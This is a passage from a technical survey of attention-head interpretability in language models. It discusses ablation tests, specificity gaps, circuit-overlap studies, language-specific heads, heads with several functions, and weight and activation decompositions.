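Rivière and Trott also changed the cue's word class, using a verb in "He swung the bat" and a noun in "The pond was drained". The two heads from Pythia-14M mostly failed to attend to these cues, and other heads attended to them instead. However, the new sentences also put the cue two tokens back, so distance alone could explain head 2's failure. Head 1's failure is more informative because that head could attend to an adjective three tokens back. It seems to attend to words that modify nouns, so "noun-modifier head" may be a better label than "disambiguation head".

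Some heads in Pythia-410M attended to the cue despite changes in both position and word class. Two, heads 7 and 14, are in the model's first layer (Rivière and Trott number layers from one). A first-layer head's attention score for two tokens can't depend on the words between them, so these heads can't be using the sentence's grammar to find the cue. They may respond to words that often occur together, or they may attend more to rarer words than to "sort", "of" and "the", like the rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found. Adding an equally rare word unrelated to the noun would help distinguish these explanations.

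Rivière and Trott then set the chosen heads' query and key matrices to zero, which makes a head spread its attention evenly. In Pythia-14M, this lowered the share of explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than the same change to other heads in the layer did, a sizeable loss for a model that ends training at 15 percent. In Pythia-410M, the difference was only 0.1 points, and it disappeared in the best-performing layer. The heads with the most flexible attention therefore had very little measurable effect in that model, perhaps because other heads do the same work.

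These losses come only from the original sentences, where the cue is the previous token. Heads 1 and 2 attend to the same word there, so we can't tell from the losses whether the model benefits from a head that follows the cue or from one that attends to the previous token.

A further comparison would replace the ambiguous noun with an unambiguous one, such as "marinated pork" for "marinated lamb". The cue has the same position and role, but there is no ambiguity to resolve. Rivière and Trott leave open whether attention to the cue depends on the noun being ambiguous. If a head attended to "marinated" just as strongly from "pork", there would be little reason to say it specialises in ambiguous words.

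### Removing the earlier context

A different kind of contrast removes distant words and checks whether the model's internal state changes. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this to test whether early layers process only nearby tokens. They cut prompts down to their last few tokens and compared the final token's residual stream with its value in the full prompt. States at different tokens have a large average part in common, which would make any two look similar, so they subtracted the average $\bar{r}$ first:

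$$\text{similarity} = \cos\left(r_{\text{full}} - \bar{r},\; r_{\text{cut}} - \bar{r}\right)$$

With five tokens of context, similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones, and it fell gradually between layers 0 and 10. With only the current token and a start token, similarity was much lower, even just after layer 0. The early layers therefore use nearby tokens, and the high similarity with five tokens is not due only to the current token dominating the early state.

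Similarity usually stayed below 1 even with ten tokens of context, so the heads also use more distant tokens to some extent. The team called this "soft specialisation". The square of the similarity is roughly the share of the state that two runs have in common, so a similarity of 0.9 means about 81 percent.

Similarity varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of token. Just after layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for most ordinary words and word pieces, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. Commas and full stops may already be collecting information about a whole clause. Some of the difference could also be an artifact of cutting the prompt. Models sometimes use an early full stop as an attention sink and give it an unusually large state, and the cut may turn an ordinary full stop into one of these.

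This test can't distinguish claims A and B with five tokens of context, because that is usually enough to include the determiner. For the example head, we have to cut "these very old" down to "very old". Under claim B, this removes the word the head's function depends on, while under claim A the head's output should barely change. From the kernel we estimated earlier, we predict that the head's weight on "very" will rise only from 0.79 to 0.87. In a model with learned position vectors, each remaining token should keep its original position number. Otherwise, a head that carries absolute position could look as though it depended on the missing word.

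## Testing the heads on other tasks and languages

For every phrase in the two-by-two design, the model has to predict a singular or plural noun. A head that copies the previous token should also help with behaviours unrelated to nouns, while a head that works only on noun phrases should not. To tell which kind a head is, we ablate it and measure how much worse the model does on the head's own task, on related and unrelated tasks, and on ordinary text.

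### Measuring damage across tasks

Li and Subramani provide two useful measures. The first compares an ablation with a matched-random control:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{original}}$ is the intact model's accuracy, $\text{acc}_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy without the parts we are testing, and $\text{acc}_{\text{random}}$ is its accuracy without a random set of parts of the same size and type. This score isn't comparable with Yao and colleagues' necessity score, which uses logit differences and has no random control.

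The second measure is the specificity gap, which Li and Subramani defined for whole circuits. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task *A* loses when we ablate the circuit for task *B*. With *n* tasks, the gap for task *A* is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If performance on a task drops 40 points when we ablate the task's own circuit and an average of 10 points when we ablate other tasks' circuits, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as ablating the task's own.

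We have to adapt this measure for a single head. The original keeps the task fixed and changes the circuit, but here we have only one head, so we keep the head fixed and change the task:

$$\text{gap}_A(h) = \Delta_A(h) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_B(h)$$

Here $\Delta_B(h)$ is the accuracy that task *B* loses when we ablate head *h*. This version is easier to distort than the original, where every loss has the same starting accuracy and chance level. A task that starts near chance can lose little accuracy, which makes the head look more specific than it is. We can reduce this problem by scoring every task as a choice between the right token and one wrong token, so that guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on every task. For mean ablation, we should again compute the average from each task's own prompts.

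The table gives results for the example head, ablated at every position. Accuracies are percentages, and losses are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss | Average loss, other layer-1 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after a determiner (own task) | 96 | 65 | 31 | 4 |
| Noun after a numeral | 95 | 65 | 30 | 4 |
| Verb agreement | 92 | 75 | 17 | 3 |
| Repeating a random sequence | 98 | 60 | 38 | 9 |
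| Next word after a split word | 94 | 63 | 31 | 6 |
| Later year in a range of dates | 90 | 76 | 14 | 3 |

On its own task, the head's necessity is (92 − 65) / 96, or 28 percent. Accuracy falls sharply even though the model still prefers "keys" after "these old", because its initial preference is weaker for many other phrases. The other five tasks lose an average of 26 points, so the specificity gap is only 5 points. If we first subtract the average loss from ablating other layer-1 heads, the gap is 27 − 21, or 6 points.

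The largest loss is on repeating a random sequence, which has no noun phrases. Claim A predicts this, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads, while claim B gives no reason to expect it. The loss also means the head must carry more than grammatical number, which would help little with repeating random tokens.

The gap depends heavily on which other tasks we choose. If we had used only verb agreement and dates, the average loss on other tasks would have been 15.5 points and the gap would have been three times as large. So it is best to choose the tasks before ablating anything and to report each loss separately.

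Testing the head on ordinary text makes the result less dependent on our choice of tasks. Ablating the example head raises the average loss on web text from 3.30 to 3.38 nats, compared with an average rise of 0.02 for the other heads in its layer. The rise is large on nouns and their adjectives, but also on the later pieces of split words and on repeated names. If the head helped only with noun phrases, ablating it would raise the loss mainly on nouns and their adjectives.

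### Circuits that damage every task

Li and Subramani applied the specificity gap to six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing sentences about people like "Mary" and "John", answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of parts. A task's circuit contained the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, with gaps in percentage points.

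| Parts in the circuit | Search method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt the task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, although few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation gave similar gaps, so the low specificity of head and MLP circuits isn't just a result of setting activations to zero.

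The gap for RelP averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. RelP circuits also had low necessity, meaning that disabling them did only slightly more damage than disabling random sets of the same size and type.

These results are weak evidence about attention heads, because the experiment ablated heads and MLP blocks together. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, it contained between 17 and all 28. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will fail at almost any task, so the gap would be close to zero even if the heads were highly specific. The Gemma models also had too few MLP blocks outside these circuits to form a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, so their necessity figures are less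 reliable. Ablating only the heads in each circuit would be a better test.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into the parts they shared and the parts found in only one, keeping only parts that appeared in the circuit for every prompt. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the parts found in only one circuit damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Whole heads and MLP blocks can therefore be fairly specific to a task, but addition was the only clear case.

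In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 parts in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. Li and Subramani measured where these heads attended from the final position, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 10 in layer 4 gave 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it behaved as an attention sink.
- Head 21 in layer 9 gave 42 percent to the start marker and 39 percent to the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attended to the answer labels more than about nine in ten heads did.
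- Head 18 in layer 15 gave 74 percent to the body of the prompt. It put 34 percent of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47 percent on the true and false values in logical expressions, and 47 percent on the names in the sentences about people.

A study of one task wouldn't show that head 18 is generic. Researchers might call it a name head if they studied only sentences about people, or a digit head if they studied only addition. But these labels come from attention patterns alone, since the case study didn't ablate the three heads separately. It also covered only the final position, and an early head like head 10 might be idle there but useful at earlier words.

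### Studies that find separate circuits

Two other studies seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested formal competence, or knowledge of the language itself, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The other five tested functional competence, the ability to do things with language, such as recalling a capital city or choosing a later year.

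Formal and functional circuits shared few connections, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks. The overlap therefore gave no evidence of a single language network. Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Both formal and functional circuits performed other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type.

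In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) studied arithmetic more closely, also in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but spelling out the expression used a different circuit, so the task seemed to matter more than the vocabulary. Arithmetic circuits performed poorly on linguistic tasks, and vice versa. This was true even for two parsing tasks: finding the part of an expression to calculate first, and finding the head word of the lowest phrase in a sentence.

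Both studies measured performance with a version of faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{original}}$ and $m_{\text{contrast}}$ are the intact model's scores on the original and contrast prompts, and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ is the model's score on the original prompt when every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the contrast prompt. A result of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's whole preference, and 0 means it preserves none. To test for transfer, we run task *A*'s prompts with task *B*'s circuit.

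This measure tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, while Li and Subramani measured how much damage its removal does. The two can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose a model has ten parts that every task needs, five that only verb agreement needs and five that only arithmetic needs. If we ablate the arithmetic circuit, agreement fails because it has lost the ten common parts, which makes the circuits look unspecific. If we instead run agreement with only the arithmetic circuit, it fails because its own five parts are missing, which makes the circuits look separate. The Jaccard index of the two circuits would be 10/20, or 0.5, close to the average of 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of different tasks.

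Ablation can also disrupt routine processing that the faithfulness test leaves intact. An MLP block in the addition circuit might produce the same output for "The key" and "The keys". Ablating the block could damage verb agreement, but replacing its output with the one from the contrast prompt would change nothing. Mean ablation over each task's own prompts only partly removes this difference.

Another difference is that Li and Subramani compared heads and MLP blocks, while the other two studies compared the connections between them. Suppose one circuit goes from the input to a head, from the head to an MLP and from the MLP to the output. In a second circuit, the same head and MLP each read the input and write directly to the output. Both circuits contain the same head and MLP, but they share only two of their five distinct connections, which gives an index of 0.4. A previous-token head could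 therefore belong to dozens of circuits that have few connections in common.

Size thresholds affect the overlap too. If two circuits each contain a random fraction *f* of the available parts, their expected Jaccard index is roughly

$$\frac{f^2}{2f - f^2} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

This gives a chance overlap of 0.053 for circuits with 10 percent of the parts and 0.013 for circuits with 2.5 percent of the connections, as in Kisako and colleagues' main analysis. Because the first figure is about four times the second, raw overlaps from the two studies shouldn't be compared.

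A circuit of fixed size can also include unrelated connections. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could do arithmetic reasonably well at the 2.5 percent threshold. Kisako and colleagues suggest that it included more connections than spelling needed, and they saw less transfer with the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The division between arithmetic and language is more convincing because it remained at both fixed sizes they tried and with these smaller circuits.

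Finally, the tasks differed. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the contrast prompts for all three rearranged the answers. The search would therefore favour parts that track the right answer's position, whatever the question. This could explain why those three circuits overlap, but not why the circuits for addition and science questions share so many parts.

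None of this shows whether a particular early head is specialised. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections may matter a great deal, so low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use independent mechanisms. A previous-token head might supply one of those connections.

### Why a shared head can still matter

Li and Subramani suggest that a head with a small specificity gap may still belong in an explanation, because models may learn operations that many behaviours reuse. This reuse could help models generalise, since the same way of retrieving an item from the text would work in new contexts. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 medium in which the circuit for sentences with names like "Mary" and "John" shared 78 percent of its heads with a circuit for naming the colour of an object.

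On this view, a head with low specificity can still be relevant to the task. Swapping what the example head carries from "these" for what it carries from "this" reverses the model's preference for "keys", however many other tasks also need the head. An explanation of how the model chooses the plural noun would be missing a step if it left the head out. The small gap is a reason not to call it a determiner head, because that name suggests a narrower function.

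However, a head can also matter to many tasks because it supports basic processing that almost any task needs. We can distinguish these cases by replacing the head's output with its output on each task's contrast prompt. If the answer changes, the head carries the information that the task depends on. If mean ablation lowers performance but this replacement doesn't, the head probably provides general support. For the example head, the replacement reverses many answers on repeated sequences. On the date task, it lowers performance by only 1 point, while mean ablation lowers it by 14. The head therefore seems to do its usual copying on repeated sequences and to provide only background support on the date task.

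### The same heads in different models

We also need to know whether the results hold in other models. Xu tested four tasks in three models, ablating previous-token heads and heads selected for each task. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after ablating the previous-token heads.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and "John" | −82 | +6 | +26 |
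| Later year in a range of dates | 0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| City where a named person lives | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

On the fourth task, continuing a sequence of weekdays or numbers, ablating these heads lowered performance by 28 points in Pythia and 57.6 in OLMoE. The same kind of head can therefore be essential to a task in one model and unnecessary in another, so a specificity gap found in one model shouldn't be assumed to hold in others.

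We can use the Pythia figures to test the specificity gap itself. If we treat the "Mary" and "John" task as the heads' own, the loss is 82 points on that task and an average of 11 on the other three, so the gap is 71 points. If we treat the date task as their own, the gap is about −39. Xu chose these heads because they attend one token back, which is a generic operation. A large gap therefore doesn't show that heads follow a specialised rule, since it can also arise when one task depends unusually heavily on a generic operation.

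Accuracy alone doesn't show what an ablation changed. Before ablation, OLMoE gave the right name in 58.6 percent of the sentences about people, but ranked it above the wrong name in 99.6 percent. In almost all of its mistakes, another word, such as "the", scored above both names. The 26-point gain in accuracy after ablation must therefore come mainly from making names more likely relative to other words, not from choosing better between the names. In the same model, ablating a set of later heads reduced the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy rose slightly. Reporting both accuracy and logit difference would reveal either kind of change.

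Xu describes previous-token heads as the main cause of OLMoE's success on dates, but the evidence for this is weak. Ablating eight previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for five heads selected for the date task. But it reduced the logit difference slightly less, by 2.21 compared with 2.33. The random control used five heads from the same layers as the task-specific heads, so it matches the previous-token heads in neither number nor layer. The results do show that ablating previous-token heads affects this task in OLMoE and has almost no effect in Pythia or OLMo.

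Based on results like these, Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. But OLMoE is the only such model in the study, and OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, also depended heavily on these heads for the city task. Testing the proposal would require several more models of both kinds.

Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, has the same author and method, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Xu also conflicts with earlier work in reporting that GPT-2 small can't do the "Mary" and "John" task, with an accuracy of 13 percent and a preference for the right name on only 57 percent of prompts. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in the same model. Low accuracy would be compatible with that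 figure, because another word can outrank both names, but a nearly even split between the names is hard to reconcile with it. One possible cause is that Xu chose names that are single tokens in the other three models, and GPT-2's tokenizer may split some of them. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results for those three models, but it is a reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that a model needs about a billion parameters for this task.

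Group results can also hide opposite effects. In OLMo, Xu found that ablating all five heads selected for the city task together lowered accuracy by 26.6 points. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, raised it by 13 points for another, and had almost no effect for the fifth. A claim about a particular head therefore requires ablating that head alone on every task.

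### Heads that matter to one language

Whole languages can also serve as comparison tasks. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for language-specific heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, $m_h$, and used a gradient to estimate how much the model needed the head on Wikipedia text in a given language:

$$\text{score}(h) = \text{mean of } \left| m_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right| \text{ where } \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} < 0, \text{ counting other cases as } 0$$

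Here *L* is the loss on the text. A negative gradient means that strengthening the head would lower the loss, so the score counts only cases where the head helps. Liu and colleagues selected the top 2 percent of heads for each language, excluding those that scored highly in every language. They then switched off the selected heads and measured perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss (lower is better). The table gives some of their results.

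| Model and language | Intact model | Without random heads | Without the language's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

Perplexities in different languages aren't directly comparable, partly because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces, so the proportional increase is a better measure. Perplexity rose by 63 percent for Chinese in Aya and by 117 percent for Indonesian in Llama. English had the smallest increase in all three models, between 13 and 20 percent. Perhaps the models have more heads that can process English, so losing a few matters less.

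The random control is rather lenient, because Liu and colleagues matched the number of heads but not their layers, and the most important heads were mostly in the early layers. Their cross-language control is stronger. They switched off each language's heads and measured perplexity in every language. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when they switched off its own heads. If the increase came only from removing heads in early layers, it should have depended much less on which language's heads they removed.

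They also tested the heads that scored highly in every language, about 1 percent of the heads in Aya and 5 percent in Llama. Switching these heads off lowered an average score for summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while switching off random heads changed it by less than a point. The heads that scored highly in every language are therefore good candidates for generic heads, though we would need to examine their attention to know what operation they perform.

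The other multilingual study mentioned earlier, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked heads only in the last twelve layers of Aya-23-8B, so it gives no evidence about early-layer heads.

A head that matters mostly for one language may still follow a generic rule. If a tokenizer splits most Thai words but few English ones, a subword-merging head will matter much more for Thai. It would pass the cross-language control even though its rule isn't specific to Thai or to any grammatical category. We could test this explanation by comparing Thai and English words that split into the same number of pieces. Writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet would help distinguish a head that responds to Hindi from one that responds to its usual script.

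A second language with a different word order could also help us distinguish claims A and B, if the model has learned one. Many Spanish adjectives follow their noun, as in "estas llaves viejas" ("these old keys"). At "viejas", the head should attend to "llaves" under claim A and to "estas" under claim B. Such phrases are common in ordinary Spanish text, so we wouldn't have to insert extra words to move the determiner further away. As in English, we should use only words that the tokenizer keeps whole.

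## When one head does several jobs

The tests so far give one description of the whole head. When we compared attention patterns on 1,000 words, the example head attended most to the previous word 94 percent of the time, and we largely ignored the other 6 percent. But a head can follow one rule on most text and a different rule on a few inputs, and averages over ordinary text can hide the second rule. Several heads can also share one operation, so each looks unimportant when we ablate it alone.

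Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, but a head could also have several functions and enough capacity for all of them.

### Mixing and switching

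The median head in Mistral-7B devotes only 23 percent of its attention outside sinks to its main operation. Oskin reached this figure by sorting attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to a matching bracket or to an earlier copy of the current token. By the same measure, he classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse and 18 as mixed. In every group of layers, including the early ones, about half of the attention went to the current token and the 64 before it.

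The result depends partly on how he defined the categories. "Content words at least 65 tokens back" was the main destination for 490 heads, more than for any other category. It can contain hundreds of tokens, while "previous token" contains only one, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long passage would count as attending to distant content.

A share of 23 percent can also arise in two ways. A head might divide its attention among several operations at every position, or it might perform one operation at a time and switch between them. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but shares averaged over 102,400 positions can't distinguish the two. We can separate them by comparing two averages:

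$$\text{switching} = \mathrm{mean}_i\Big(\max_k\, a_i(k)\Big) - \max_k\Big(\mathrm{mean}_i\, a_i(k)\Big)$$

Here $a_i(k)$ is the share of attention that operation *k* gets at position *i*. A head that always divides its attention equally among four operations scores 0. If a head instead gives all its attention to one operation at each position, and to each of the four equally often, it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and, unlike the first head, needs a separate description for each operation.

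### A head that changes with its context

Head 4 in layer 1 (1.4) of a small four-layer model without MLPs clearly switches between jobs. The model can fill in Python docstrings, the text that describes what a function does. For example, if a function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "files", its docstring might have a line for each that starts with ":param" and the argument's name. After the lines for "load" and "size", the model has to predict "files". On a version of this task with extra arguments that rule out simpler strategies, the model ranked the right name first 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

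Head 1.4 contributes to this circuit in two places. At the comma after "size" in the function's definition, it attends to "size", much like a previous-token head. At the third ":param", it attends to the "size" that followed the previous ":param", as an induction head would. Patching the head's output over the whole prompt would combine these two effects.

To distinguish the two behaviours, we can give the model a special token, three random words and the special token again. At the second special token, an induction head should attend to the first word and a previous-token head to the last. When the special token is "param", head 1.4 behaves like an induction head. When it is a comma, the head attends mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it is an ordinary word like "lemon", the head attends to the start of the text and appears to be idle. The current token doesn't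 fully determine the behaviour, because the head seems to switch to induction at a comma if the token before it is an equals sign.

A follow-up study classified about 5 million attention patterns of this head on web text and code. Attention to recent tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and patterns that fitted no category. In many of the unclassified patterns, the head attended from one line break to another with deeper indentation. The study then built prompts for three behaviours and made the head attend only to the start of the text, at one position at a time.

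| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before → after | Average probability of right token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Line break to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The change did little damage except at the position where the head showed the behaviour, so all three behaviours can matter to the model's predictions. But these prompts were built to bring out each behaviour, so the table doesn't show how often the model depends on these behaviours in ordinary text. Someone who labelled the head by its most common pattern would have called it a previous-token head and missed the behaviour with the largest effect on accuracy.

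*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites this head to illustrate that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does. Ablating one position at a time helps, but we first need to know which positions belong together.

### Grouping the inputs

To find a head's functions, we sample positions from ordinary text, set aside those where the head is idle, and group the rest by where it attends and what it outputs. We then test each group separately. We can count a head as idle when at least 90 percent of its attention is on sinks, which is Oskin's cutoff. By this measure, the median head in Mistral-7B was idle at 3.8 percent of positions, but a quarter of the heads were idle at more than 22.6 percent.

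Earlier work had found that an early head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined this head on a broad sample of text and found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from later to earlier pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

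They took the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. This caution matters especially for early heads, because a key in an early layer largely reflects the token it came from. For years, the key always comes from the token "1", and for line breaks it always comes from a line break, so even a head that only copied the previous token could show separate clusters for them.

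The distance between the tokens is better evidence. The previous line break is usually many tokens back, so attending to it needs its own rule, but a rule of attending to the previous piece could explain both years and split words. Two results count against using one rule for both. When Luger and colleagues looked for features that the head's weights treat like a year feature, the closest were all about years. And when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way. A general rule for joining pieces doesn't explain that cutoff. They found the cutoff only by testing the whole range, so a proposed rule is worth testing on inputs beyond the examples that suggested it.

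The opposite mistake is to count one function several times. Luger and colleagues also studied a middle-layer head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. The texts that activated it most contained no such questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, it copied content that the model had already marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this is one general function, although they checked only a handful of examples.

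*Copy Suppression* gives a similar account of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Studies of narrow tasks had found that the head favoured wrong answers. Its main function across all kinds of text is to lower the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the context. This function explains 76.9 percent of the head's impact. The number of tasks a head affects is therefore a poor guide to how many functions it has.

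Grouping the example head's inputs reveals one exception to claim A. Line breaks make up 4 percent of the tokens outside noun phrases. At a line break, the head puts 0.75 of its attention on the previous line break and only 0.10 on the previous token. At the other tokens, it puts 0.80 on the previous token. The average over both is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.77, the figure we used earlier. Ablating the head only at line breaks raises the loss on the next token from 2.4 to 2.7 nats, while ablating other layer-1 heads there raises it by 0.02 on average. The head therefore has a second function, though a rare one. Neither rule names a linguistic category, so the head is still generic, but "attends one token back, except at line breaks" describes it better than claim A alone.

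### Operations shared between heads

Shared operations often become visible when we ablate two heads together. If Δ is the drop in the logit difference, the interaction between heads *g* and *h* is

$$I(g,h) = \Delta(g,h) - \Delta(g) - \Delta(h)$$

Suppose ablating two heads separately reduces performance by 0.2 and 0.3, but ablating both reduces it by 2.1. The interaction is 1.6, which suggests that either head can largely compensate for the loss of the other. If ablating each head reduces performance by 1.5 and ablating both reduces it by 1.6, the interaction is −1.4. In that case, the model probably needs both, perhaps because one reads the other's output.

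Patching in only one direction can miss some pairs of heads that share a job. Noising one head, by replacing its output with its output from the corrupt run, does little harm if the other head can replace it. Denoising one head restores little if the model needs both. Patching in both directions is the safest way to find both kinds of pair.

An interaction of zero doesn't prove that the heads have separate functions. Two heads might follow the same attention rule but carry different information, in which case their effects could simply add up.

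Small models suggest two reasons why heads share work. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a model with three heads and two regression tasks. All three heads contributed to both tasks, and one contributed negatively to the first and positively to the second. When the model had enough heads, each task had its own pair of heads, so a shortage of heads seems to have caused the sharing. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes that heads also share work because the information a head should copy from one token may depend on other tokens that it doesn't attend to.

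Heads in language models also show some signs of sharing work. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) noted that many heads seem to do the same thing on part of the data, but found no clear case of superposition across heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention layers into smaller learned units and found that about 25 percent of these units were spread over several of the original heads.

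### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

Parameter decomposition looks for units that can cross the boundaries between heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For the queries of head *h*, this is

$$W_Q^h \approx \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^{\top}$$

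Here piece *c* reads the same direction $v_c$ from the residual stream for every head, and adds the direction $u_c^h$ to the queries of head *h*. Training favours a set of pieces where only a few are needed on any given input. Ablating the others should hardly change the output, even if an adversary chooses the most damaging combination of ablations.

If we split the keys in the same way, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

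$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,c'} (x_i\cdot v_c)\;\big(u_c^{h\top} R_{j-i}\, \tilde u_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(\tilde v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

The symbols with tildes belong to the keys, and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation that RoPE applies at that distance. We can now remove one pair from the scores and leave everything else in place.

In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query piece and one key piece, which are active on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens respectively. This pair favours short distances in several of the layer's heads. Removing the pair eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating head 1 alone would leave some of this operation intact in the other heads.

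These heads seem to carry different information, since the parts of the residual stream they read mostly overlap no more than they would by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak evidence, but it makes sense for a model to divide the work, because a single head can read only a small part of the state at the previous token and several heads together can read more.

The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Most heads in the layer, including head 1, use this pair to attend to these tokens, at distances that vary by head. Ablating the query piece would disrupt both operations, so it is better to remove one pair at a time. The second key piece also responds to some common words, including "the" and "and", so it could easily look like a determiner detector in tests on noun phrases alone.

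A third operation is closer to grammar. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and it interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there", mainly in head 3. Together they detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems", but they also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The operation is specialised in that describing it requires a class of verbs, but it matches kinds of words whether or not they belong together. These results come from one small model, so they show what an early layer can do, but not how common this behaviour is.

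### Features in a head's output

Sparse autoencoders split activations instead of weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* trains one on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed side by side before the output matrix mixes them. Each feature has a separate set of weights for each head, and the size of each set indicates how much that head contributes. A feature with large weights in three heads may reflect an operation they share.

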